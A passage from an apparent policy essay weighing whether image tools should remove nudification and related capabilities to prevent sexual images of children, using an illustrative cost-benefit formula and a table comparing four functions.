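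The user who makes the image is also responsible, but a court usually deals with that user only after the harm. Some people would rather spend money on education, victim support and policing. Kale and colleagues acknowledge the worry that technical safeguards lead people to believe, wrongly, that technology can solve the problem. Schools and police are still needed, but they can't stop a tool from generating a nude image of a child seconds after someone uploads her picture.

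A more serious difficulty is that customers lose lawful uses when a capability is removed, and a provider facing a large fine has little reason to consider their loss. EDRi and its partners accept that the harms are severe, but they object to the EU ban's vague terms and hurried passage. They also fear that it could hinder security testing and services that help people reduce risks. They add that data protection also helps victims, and that the package containing the ban weakened it.

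These are good reasons to write a ban narrowly and consult the people it affects, but weaker reasons to let photo-editing software undress children during the consultation. A ban on nudifying pictures of real children would have almost no effect on the lawful uses that EDRi wants to protect, provided that companies could comply without also blocking lawful edits that resemble the banned ones.

### Weighing removal against narrower safeguards

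Whether to remove a function depends on how severe the harm is, how much legitimate use the function has, how well narrower safeguards work, and how many offenders would get the same image elsewhere. A rough formula shows how these factors interact.

Let a be the share of requests that are abusive, m the share of those that the narrower safeguards miss, and d the share of offenders who would succeed with another tool. H is the harm that one abusive image does, and B is the benefit of one harmless use. Removal does more good than harm if:

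a · m · (1 − d) · H > (1 − a) · B

The left side is the harm that removal prevents per request, and the right side is the benefit that it destroys.

A photo editor might have the same figures as the invented service in the earlier calculation, with 1 request in 10,000 being abusive and the filter missing 1 per cent of those. If half the offenders would succeed elsewhere, removing the whole editor would prevent one abusive image for every 2 million requests. Removal would then be worthwhile only if that image did more harm than about 2 million harmless edits did good. Without a filter, the comparison would be with about 20,000 harmless edits.

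Now suppose that 90 per cent of requests to a nudification tool are abusive, and that its checks miss half of the abusive ones because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Suppose again that half the offenders would succeed elsewhere. The left side is then 0.225 · H and the right side is 0.1 · B. Removal is the better choice unless a harmless use does more than twice as much good as an abusive image does harm, which is very hard to believe.

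The inputs are invented, and people won't agree on the value of H. Nearly everyone accepts some weighing of convenience against abuse. Some would say that no amount of convenience can justify the abuse of one child, but applied consistently, that principle would also require removing the cameras from phones. The formula is mainly useful for showing which facts could change the answer. Legitimate use matters most in these two examples, and displacement makes removal pointless only when it is nearly total.

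### Applying the test to four functions

| Function | Severity | Legitimate use lost | Narrower safeguards | Displacement | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification of identifiable people | High, and always to a real person | Very little | Weak, because a photo doesn't show consent | Likely for determined offenders, less so for pupils | Yes |
| Any sexual output | High if it shows a child, usually low if it shows an invented adult | A lot | Useful in a closed service, weak in an open-weight model | Likely | Not by law, but developers of open-weight models have good reason to |
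| Any edit to a picture of a minor | High for sexual edits, negligible for most others | A lot | Refuse edits to bodies and clothing | Same as for nudification | Only while narrower safeguards fail their tests |
| Any depiction of children | High for abuse images, none for most others | An enormous amount | Several, in a closed service | Likely | No, except in tools for adult sexual images |

Nudification is the clearest case for removal. Removal should cover images of adults as well as children, because a tool that nudifies only adults has to estimate the age of everyone pictured and will sometimes get it wrong. A general-purpose editor should refuse all such requests, and nobody should sell an app built to accept them. Adults with a good reason could still use a specialist service that checked consent.

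A ban on all sexual output would also remove nude art, sex education, medical pictures and lawful pornography. A closed service can usually protect children without such a ban, by refusing to sexualise photographs of real people or anyone who might be a minor. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on such checks, so it has more reason to leave sexual content out of the training data. A United States law requiring this would probably be unconstitutional, so the decision would be left to the developer.

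Whether a tool refuses every edit to pictures of minors or only changes to their bodies and clothing, it relies on the same age check, which fails if the software takes a 16-year-old for 20. Refusing to undress anyone, whatever their age, protects her and still lets a father brighten a picture of his daughter's football match. A provider should block all edits to pictures of minors only as a temporary measure, for instance if tests show that its editor still sexualises children whom it has correctly recognised.

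A model that couldn't depict children would be useless for picture books, school materials and family scenes. The experiments by Creţu and colleagues suggest that filtering images of children out of the training data would give little protection. A generator sold to make pornography is different because its customers have no legitimate need for a picture of a child, so its provider should remove that capability as thoroughly as it can.
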